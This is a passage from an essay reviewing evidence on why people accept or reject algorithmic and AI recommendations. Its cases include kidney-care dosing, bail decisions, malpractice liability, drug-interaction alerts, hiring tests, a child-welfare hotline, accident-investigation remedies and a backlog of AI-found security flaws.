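Caring more about patients weakens this effect. If *H* were 100 and the blame stayed the same, the doctor would switch to any alternative that failed in fewer than about 18.5% of cases. But blame usually grows with the harm, so higher stakes may not weaken it much.

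Blame for unusual choices also usefully discourages reckless experiments. Usual practice often has years of evidence behind it, and a doctor should want good evidence before abandoning it. But the failure rates in the example already account for all the evidence, so only blame explains why the doctor turns down the better treatment.

### Dose changes in kidney care

Preti's study of kidney care shows how doctors treated both kinds of advice. The AI system recommended doses of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production for dialysis patients with anemia. Guidelines set a target of 10 to 12 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter of blood. Patients below the target may feel exhausted, and those above it face a higher risk of death. The system predicted how each patient's hemoglobin would respond to different doses, then recommended one that balanced reaching the target against the cost of the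 drugs. Its advice appeared after each monthly blood test, and the doctor could accept, reject or ignore it.

Preti's main analysis used 584,379 of the 1.5 million recommendations, from eight of the ten countries. Portugal and Spain supplied 80% of those. Most of the discarded records came from physician identifiers with more than 200 recommendations a month, which suggested that several doctors were sharing each one. The 1,066 remaining physicians accepted 55.3% of the recommendations, rejected 41.4% and ignored the rest.

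The table shows how acceptance varied in Preti's most detailed model, which adjusted for differences between patients, physicians and clinics. In the guideline rows, the baseline is advice to give the drug to a patient within the target range.

| Feature of the recommendation or physician | Difference in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keeps the previous dose instead of changing it | +30 |
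| Withholds the drug above the target, as guidelines advise | +23 |
| Withholds the drug below the target, against guidelines | −37 |
| Gives the drug above the target, against guidelines | About 0 |
| Physician has about 3.4 more years at the company's clinics | +6 |

The drop of 37 points comes from only 222 cases. Doctors were also no less willing to accept advice to give the drug when hemoglobin was above the target, although that advice conflicted with the guidelines too. The guidelines warn most strongly against keeping hemoglobin above 13, so a small dose for a patient just over 12 may have seemed defensible.

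When guidelines left more room for judgment, doctors were 41 points less likely to accept a recommendation to raise a dose than one to leave it unchanged, and 36 points less likely to accept one to lower it. When a patient's blood test was below the target, giving doctors a clear reason to raise the dose, the gap between an increase and an unchanged dose shrank to about 8 points.

Preti found weak evidence that experienced doctors accepted more advice, contrary to the expectation that they would accept less. The estimated effect of tenure was 6 points, but it was close to zero in simpler models, and tenure counts only years at the company, not a doctor's whole career. The number of recommendations a doctor had already handled made no clear difference. Longer-serving doctors were slightly more inclined than others to accept advice that strong guidelines supported.

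Doctors may prefer unchanged doses partly out of habit, not in response to the AI. A doctor who repeated last month's dose without reading the advice would appear to accept every recommendation to keep the dose and reject every recommendation to change it, so habit could produce much of the 30-point difference. The pattern also held when a different physician had written the previous prescription, so pride in one's own decisions cannot fully explain it.

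Good judgment could produce the same pattern. A stable patient may be better off without a change, and a doctor may reasonably refuse a lower dose if they suspect the recommendation is meant to save money. Fear of blame could also play a part. Differences between clinics explained about 20% of the variation in acceptance, compared with 9% for differences between physicians. This suggests local norms matter, but doctors may follow them because they fear criticism or because colleagues taught them to work that way.

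The study cannot separate these motives because it did not randomize the recommendations or the doctors' exposure to blame. It also did not test which recommendations were correct. A clinic could test the effect of blame by promising a randomly chosen half of its doctors that it would defend them if they followed the system's advice. If those doctors accepted more changes than the others, fear of blame had probably reduced acceptance.

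### What the law protects

Malpractice law turns this difference in blame into a difference in liability. An injured patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered how this applies to AI advice. In simplified form, a doctor's position after an injury depends on what the AI recommended:

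| | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended something else |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | The law protects the doctor | The doctor risks liability |
| Doctor did the opposite | The doctor risks liability | The law protects the doctor, even if the AI was right |

In this table, the doctor is safe whenever the treatment is standard, whatever the AI advises. The safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm decisions. In a passage that Radiology Business quotes, Price and colleagues wrote that current law "incentivizes physicians to minimize the potential value of AI".

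They did not expect this to last. According to MedTech Dive, they thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care. HealthExec reports that they expected courts to accept AI advice as a defense for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting it. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law*, however, Gerke still says the law may discourage doctors from relying on correct advice that departs from standard care.

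This argument concerns legal incentives, which doctors may not know about or act on. Gerke's team held focus groups on liability with 18 surgeons in the United States and Europe (Medical Economics, 2025). The surgeons did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected that to change. They generally accepted final responsibility even when they used AI.

### Jurors and the ignored warning

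Jurors may already be judging doctors against AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered two hypothetical malpractice cases. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and a different abnormality in the other. Participants held the radiologist more responsible if an AI system had found what the radiologist missed. Lead author Michael Bernstein said this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI.

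Here the threat of blame encourages doctors to accept the AI's advice, whereas Price and colleagues worried that it would make them reject it. The AI in the experiment gave a correct warning, which became evidence against the doctor who dismissed it. Radiologists who feared such cases might order more tests whenever the AI flagged a scan, and some of those tests would harm healthy patients. The experiment does not show how jurors would judge that harm, because both hypothetical patients had a real abnormality.

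Jurors seem to add more blame when a radiologist misses an abnormality that the AI found than they remove when the AI missed it too. According to the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists gained little when the AI had also missed the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced the extra blame for disagreeing with it. Jurors who know that an AI raises many false alarms have less reason to think a radiologist careless for dismissing one of its alerts.

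In a follow-up experiment reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The two versions of the case differed only in whether the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

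Both radiologists made the same mistake, so participants seem to have given credit for visible effort. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice would take longer but reduce liability for missed findings. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading as legal protection without checking whether it finds more bleeds. The results may not fully apply to real trials, since the participants only read about a case.

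Elish, who studied the nurses using Sepsis Watch, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they may have had little control over what happened. They protect the system and the organizations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. A radiologist who signs the report could be in this position if managers chose the AI and allowed only a minute for each scan. Gerke told Medical Economics that physicians and hospitals currently bear the liability, and contracts with vendors can settle who pays long before a case reaches court. If the people who choose an AI system escape the blame for its mistakes, they have less reason to insist on a good one or to give reviewers enough time.

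### A recommendation that takes the blame

A recommendation can also make an unusual decision safer for the person making it, if others will blame whoever issued the recommendation. US judges risk blame when they decide whether a defendant must post bail to leave jail before trial. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have behaved well, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*. A judge who worries about blame will therefore tend to be too harsh.

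Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law that gave judges some protection from blame. An algorithm already scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and court staff could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

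The law recommended release without money bail for two groups that made up about 90% of defendants. Judges had been releasing only about a third of them this way. After the law, that share rose by about 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

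The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from new information. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the law. The recommendation was the same on both sides of the boundary between low and moderate risk, and a similar comparison there suggested that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions near the cutoff by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

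Albright explains the effect with a model in which a judge demands money bail if

*P*<sub>m</sub> × *C*<sub>m</sub> > *P*<sub>d</sub> × *C*<sub>d</sub>

Here *P*<sub>m</sub> is the chance that the defendant would commit misconduct if released, and *C*<sub>m</sub> is the harm to the judge if that happens. *P*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *C*<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the judge from jailing someone. With invented figures of 10 for *C*<sub>m</sub>, 2 for *C*<sub>d</sub> and 50% for *P*<sub>d</sub>, the judge demands money bail from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation lets the judge shift half the blame to the legislature, *C*<sub>m</sub> falls to 5 and the cutoff rises to 20%, so the judge becomes more lenient without learning anything new about the defendant.

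Albright did not measure blame directly, and says only that the results are consistent with this explanation. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to go along with a default. Anecdotes support the blame explanation. Albright cites a report that after New York changed its law, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail had gone against a risk assessment.

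Other evidence suggests that courtroom algorithms usually matter less. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomized trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes as judges without them. Kentucky's recommendation may have had more influence because it came from the legislature, which could take more of the blame than a software developer could.

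An algorithm can protect people from blame simply by seeming objective. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to estimate the value of a house and then gave them a second estimate from either an algorithm or a human estate agent. Some participants were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a loan application that somebody else would examine. When participants did not know how accurate the adviser was, those filling in the application relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. In a second experiment, the preference for the algorithm over the human was stronger when people's goal was to be objective instead of accurate.

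Information about accuracy made the algorithm less useful for deflecting blame. A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on the estate agent in both situations, but had less effect on reliance on the algorithm when people had to report the value. Similarly, the mock jurors who knew the AI's error rates blamed radiologists less for disagreeing with it. Publishing an AI's error rates may therefore make it harder to shift blame to the AI and safer to disagree with it.

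### Judges facing election

Elections change how much a judge has to fear from a visible mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares judges who were up for reelection with those who were not. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced reelection in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants before trial, according to the online appendix.

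Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and soon after it they returned to their earlier behavior. The temporary change looks like political selection, because judges were more willing to accept the same kind of advice when ignoring it could have lost them the election. If they had come to trust the algorithm more, they would have had no obvious reason to stop following it after the election. But judges who wanted to seem tough might have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm.

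The extra detentions did little to reduce the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But a real benefit would have been hard to detect. If judges detained an extra 10 of every 100 defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and 3 of those 10 would otherwise have committed misconduct, overall misconduct would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, because such recommendations made up a fifth of cases. Greater compliance might have been an improvement, since Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

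## Does acceptance follow correctness?

Champions, quotas and fear of blame all affect which recommendations people accept. These forces would do little damage if they usually favored the right recommendations, as they would if champions backed only sound proposals and departments fought only bad ones. Premise 2 is that these forces are only weakly related to correctness, and premise 3 is the conclusion that human review selects partly for palatability. Both would be doubtful if people accepted correct advice far more often than wrong advice. If they don't, the reason may be politics, overwork or habit.

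### Tested changes in US cities

One of the clearest comparisons of what worked with what was adopted concerns advice from people, not AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to government services, helped 30 US cities run 73 randomized trials of changes to their letters, emails and other messages. A typical change simplified a letter about an unpaid traffic fine so that more people would pay. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) later asked every department involved whether it had used the new version after its trial ended.

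The departments had adopted changes from only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted a tested change |
|---|---|
| The change had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
| The change had a positive effect that could be due to chance | 25% |
| The change had a statistically significant positive effect | 30% |
| The city already sent the message before the trial | 67% |
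| The city first sent the message for the trial | 12% |

Strong evidence made little visible difference to adoption. Cities adopted changes from 10 of the 33 trials with significant gains and 10 of the other 40, as calculated from the reported percentages. With numbers this small, a significant result could have raised adoption by as much as 26 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 15. The size of the gain may have mattered more. Cities adopted changes from 38% of the trials in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, though this difference could be due to chance. Researchers and officials had predicted 49% and 13%.

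The gap in adoption between existing and new messages is much clearer. A city that mails a tax letter every year already has staff and a routine for sending it, so adopting a better version only means changing the words. A letter created for a trial has no such routine, and somebody has to decide to keep sending it. When cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing afterward. The gap was nearly the same for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage does not explain it. It was also about as large between trials in the same city, so it does not just reflect differences in how well cities are run.

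DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia rather than rivalry when cities don't adopt successful changes. The cities had settled political and legal objections before the trials began, and the staff who would have to adopt the changes had helped design them. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the top answer was for leaders to make it a priority. Stronger evidence and reminders came last. One employee explained that when a manager does not expect this kind of work, "it falls off their priority list".

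So a weak link between evidence and adoption is not in itself a sign of politics, since it appeared here in a setting where political objections were mostly absent. A new mailing creates work, which makes it a little less welcome than new wording, but it could lapse without anyone opposing it.

The results do not rule out the influence of politics either. Ideas that would have offended somebody powerful probably never reached a trial, and leaders may prioritize whatever brings them credit. Champions may also matter. Cities adopted changes from 33% of trials when a staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department, compared with 19% when none remained, though that difference too could be due to chance.

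Cities responded to evidence when it was easy to act on. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, they adopted 90% of the changes with significant results (about nine of ten) and 45% of the others (five of eleven). These numbers are small, but they suggest that officials could recognize a good result and mostly failed later, when somebody had to carry out the change. Cities still missed most of the possible benefit. Averaged over all the trials, the adopted changes improved outcomes, such as the share of bills paid, by an estimated 0.89 percentage points, compared with 2.70 if cities had adopted every beneficial change.

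### What an override rate can show

Hospitals have much more data on acceptance, because their software logs each warning a doctor dismisses. Many of these warnings are about prescriptions, for example that two drugs are dangerous together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

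Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate does not show that doctors are rejecting good advice. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who acts on those 20 and dismisses the rest overrides 80% of alerts and makes no mistakes. A doctor who dismisses those 20 and acts on 20 irrelevant ones also overrides 80%, but makes 40 mistakes.

To tell these doctors apart, somebody has to check the overrides, usually by comparing the patient's record and the doctor's stated reason with guidelines. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The alerts differed between hospitals, and the standards for judging overrides probably did too. The stated reasons are not much help, because one of the most common, "Will monitor", could reflect careful judgment or just be a quick way to close the window. Only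 five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

In an older study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, HealthExec reported. The alerts date from 2009 to 2011, so they are weak evidence about present-day software. Overall rates can also hide large differences between types of alert. A later review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gives the figures for each type. The table shows six of the eight types. Its last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

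| Subject of the alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Switch to a drug on the approved list | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

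Clinicians overrode the kidney and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts and usually right to override the allergy alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two as equally serious problems.

Politics could explain part of this pattern. When doctors follow alerts about the approved list, the savings often go to somebody else, which may be why clinicians overrode these alerts most. But clinicians made many more mistakes with the kidney alerts, which protected patients and didn't threaten anyone's authority. They may have lacked the time to check kidney function, or underestimated how much it mattered.

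The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, stop paying proper attention to any of them. This explanation is plausible, but researchers seldom measure alert fatigue directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition and found one in only a single review. That review used the number of alerts as a substitute for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that researchers need to test. Only three of the 22 reviews recorded whether overrides were appropriate.

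Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should make doctors override all types of alert at similar rates, including the important ones. In Nanji's data, clinicians overrode 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs but 85% of those about the approved drug list, so they still distinguished between types, even if often badly. Designing clearer kidney and interaction alerts might have helped them more than sending fewer alerts.

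Ray and colleagues suggest that a better measure of fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This measure could also help separate fatigue from politics, because fatigue builds up over time, whereas an alert that exposes a doctor to criticism is unwelcome from the first day.

Acceptance rates for AI advice, like override rates, do not measure whether the advice was correct. Preti's figures from kidney care, for example, do not show how many of the rejected recommendations would have helped.

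### Overruling algorithms in courts, hiring and retail

Researchers can test overrides more directly where the goal is narrow and somebody records the result. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases using an algorithm. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

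A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because the strict judge releases fewer defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released commit misconduct. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

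The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use outcomes for defendants the lenient judges released to estimate how those the strict judges detained would have behaved.

By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

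The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar-looking records. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained too many people with out-of-state addresses, even though those addresses predicted little.

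After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. They may have feared becoming the next target of public anger, or they may have remembered the case vividly, which is the explanation Angelova and colleagues favor. Haste may also have contributed, because judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

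Hiring managers also seem to make poor choices when they overrule algorithms. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced a test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could consider the rating but did not have to follow it. Half of the workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay, and the test helped find them. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had lasted 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had lasted 18 days longer than those rated red.

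Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a lower rating over one with a higher rating. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when compared with managers whose applicants had similar ratings. If most exceptions had been made for good reasons, such as an impressive interview, those workers should have stayed longer. At the firms that measured output, there was also no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

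Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, but could not say which. They cite a study of elite firms where shared leisure activities were among the strongest influences on hiring. The difference matters here because favoring applicants who would be good company is closer to politics than misreading an interview is. Some apparent exceptions may also not be real, because the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test.

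In a pilot at the clothing chain Zara, managers who followed an algorithm's advice on clearance prices increased clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE, a Spanish business school. Zara then introduced the system worldwide, but managers began to ignore it, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices when it recommended no change, and made deeper cuts than it recommended.

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how Zara managers responded to a system's recommendations over seven clearance campaigns. UCLA Anderson Review reports that managers followed the system more after small changes to the information displayed, even though the method behind the recommendations stayed the same. The display needed to emphasize revenue, the company's actual goal. Managers may previously have been trying to clear the racks, in which case they overrode the system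 because they disagreed about the goal, not to defend their authority.

Managers at a parts retailer overrode an algorithm's stocking advice about 48% of the time for one type of product, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases, either by leaving good advice alone or by changing bad advice in the right direction. Whether they improved on the algorithm depends on how often it would have been right by itself. The managers' 53% would be an improvement if that rate was 40%, but much worse if it was 70%.

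### Staff who caught wrong scores

People can also reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, which they must do to act as a safeguard. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found this among staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on the family's public records. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would end up in care, it labeled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

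A software fault then caused some records to reach the tool as zeros, so it showed hotline workers the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabeled reports, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labeled reports was larger than nine points.

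The workers were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed. The workers seem to have recognized real need, because when social workers visited families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

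Workers asked a supervisor for permission more often when the label was wrong, even though asking takes effort and invites criticism. This is good evidence that reviewers do not merely accept what is convenient. The workers still made use of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received a mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71%.

The hotline workers were well placed to notice wrong scores, however. They had heard the call, they could open the original records, which the fault had not affected, and they had learned to do the job without a score. Staff who had always relied on the tool might not have noticed the errors. A flaw in the model would also have been harder to catch than missing data. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from the tool's intended score, which could also have been wrong about the child.

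The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the group with the highest scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. Fear of blame could explain this, because failing to investigate a case in which a child is later hurt is far worse for a worker's career than making an unnecessary visit. But the workers may also have found it easier to notice history that the fault had erased, because it was still in the family's file.

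Medicine and the courts offer other cases in which people were right to depart from the advice. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. A doctor choosing a drug for a parent has little reason to worry about blame, so expertise is a more plausible explanation than politics. But they also cite research on atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines.

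The advice may also be worse than the judgment it is supposed to improve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison in which the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, made more mistakes than judges working alone and recommended cash bail too readily. A judge who often overrode that tool could look stubborn in an acceptance log while making better decisions.

Correctness affects what people accept across these settings, but how much varies widely. Its influence seems strongest when reviewers have their own source of information and can act on it without setting up anything new. This pattern supports a moderate version of premise 3, in which palatability could influence decisions, but it doesn't show that palatability does.

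### Separating politics from other causes

To measure political selection, researchers would need to vary how welcome a recommendation is while holding its quality constant. They would also need to rule out the main rival explanations, each by varying a different factor.

| Explanation | What researchers could vary at random | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Who gains or loses from the recommendation | People accept the same advice less often when their own group loses |
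| Poor advice | Whether the recommendation is correct | People reject mainly the wrong recommendations |
| Workload | How many recommendations each person must review | People reject more correct advice, or accept more wrong advice, on busy days |
| Inertia | Whether a routine for carrying out the action already exists | People adopt more advice when it fits a routine, whoever benefits |

Workload is part of a recommendation's palatability when the recommendation itself creates the extra work, as it did for the warehouse buyers. A backlog of other recommendations awaiting review is a separate factor, because it makes every recommendation harder to judge, whether welcome or not.

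The warehouse company could run such an experiment on small stock transfers, because it would soon know whether each one was a good idea. The system might recommend moving 50 crates of yogurt from one region to another. For a randomly chosen half of these transfers, the company would announce in advance that the sending manager's region will get credit for any savings. For the rest, head office would get the credit. The advice and the work would be the same in both halves, so a higher acceptance rate in the first would reveal political selection. Later sales would show whether the prospect of credit had led managers to accept more good transfers, more bad ones or both.

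If managers accept about 50% of transfers, the company would need roughly 1,600 in each group being compared to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and more if a few managers review them all. Most organizations make too few large decisions to test the effect of politics this way, although politics probably matters most in those decisions.

Some existing studies meet part of this standard. Almog's image-sorting experiment comes closest, because it varied only what the evaluator could see and every image had a known answer, though little was at stake. The payments to workers in Sialkot changed who benefited from a technique without changing the technique. The software fault on the hotline changed whether the advice was correct but did not affect the workers' interests, so it shows that the workers could detect errors, but not how they would have treated equally good advice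 that suited them less.

Better information cannot explain the extra leniency that Albright found among Kentucky judges, but either protection from blame or respect for the legislature could.

A study of sentencing in Maryland used clerical mistakes to examine this question. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people there sometimes miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. For violent offenses, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too short and discount those that were mistakenly too long. Both kinds were wrong, so correctness alone does not explain why judges treated them differently. The judges may have found leniency more welcome, or they may have sincerely thought the guidelines were too harsh.

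## What this selection does to safety

Political selection can make an organization less safe. Its staff may drop correct warnings and approve wrong proposals because they favor recommendations that people like. The organization may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, because it assumes reviewers have already caught the dangerous mistakes.

The earlier example of 1,000 recommendations shows how that false assurance can arise. The political reviewer stopped 210 of the 300 wrong recommendations, or 70%, but stopped 90% of the unwelcome ones and only 50% of the welcome ones. Suppose the warehouse company knows the 70% figure and decides it no longer needs to try approved changes in one region first. For a welcome change, the review is weaker than the company thinks, and there is no longer a trial that might expose a mistake.

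### Accident reports and weak remedies

The closest evidence on unwelcome warnings comes from accident investigations. Investigators write their recommendations without AI, but they are supposed to report problems the organization would rather not hear about, such as badly designed equipment.

In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) start from an ideal in which investigators identify the causes of an accident and the organization fixes them. Earlier research attributed departures from this ideal to cognitive and political biases. Lundberg and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because the factors that modern accident models use to explain accidents also affect investigations. According to a summary by Hutchinson, they accept that it may be practically rational to choose a reasonable fix within the limits of the situation.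 They end with "a warning against believing in the rationality – but not the sensibility" of the process.

Hospital researchers have measured the result by sorting remedies according to how much they depend on people changing their behavior. In the examples from *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), a strong remedy might change the electronic record so that only a fairly senior doctor can authorize different criteria for an emergency call. A medium one might standardize how staff communicate, and a weak one might offer training.

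Strong remedies are rare. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of local health care investigations, classed fewer than 7% of recommendations as strong or system-focused. *Our first review* also found that most recommendations in Hong Kong's public hospitals were weak. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. One root cause was unclear speech between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but the investigators did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, which would not change how staff discuss doses.

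Weak remedies are usually easier to accept than strong ones. A training session is cheap, leaves every department's routine alone and implies that an individual made a mistake. Redesign costs money and may suggest that managers tolerated a dangerous system. Investigators who work for the hospital also have to get along with the people they criticize. But the "Black Box" review also gives reasons for weak remedies that are less political, including a lack of training and methods of analysis that direct attention to individuals. If politics is the main reason, outside investigators with equal training should recommend redesign more often than the hospital's own investigators when both examine the same incidents.

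The ratings also describe how likely a type of remedy is to work, not whether patients became safer. Still, if investigators leave out the strong remedies, a hospital board can approve every recommendation it receives without fixing the cause of an accident. Its records would show a completed investigation and full acceptance but not the missing remedies, much as the warehouse director's records would not show the proposal the analyst left out.

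### Security flaws found by AI

AI systems now produce warnings faster than people can check them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The number of volunteers and companies maintaining the software has not grown nearly as fast.

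Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of what happens to its findings. These are the figures for November 2, 2026:

| What had happened | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The project's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
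| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was only 6% (97 fixes from 1,596 reports), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Many reports in both counts were recent, so a low share does not mean that maintainers had refused to act.

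Some correct warnings never reached a maintainer. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers came from this process. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 reports directly, without the same independent check. Some of the remaining confirmed findings were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it had yet to report many real bugs because it lacked the capacity.

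These warnings are unwelcome because they create work, often unpaid, and expose mistakes. But a shortage of people may explain the backlog better than politics does. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports that arrived in one email to pancake, the main developer of radare2, a program for analyzing other software. Pancake spotted no false alarms among them. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its policy is to publish and fix any known flaw within 24 hours, which would have meant a fix about every four minutes. By comparison, more than 100 developers worked for about two months on the Firefox browser release that fixed 271 AI-found flaws.

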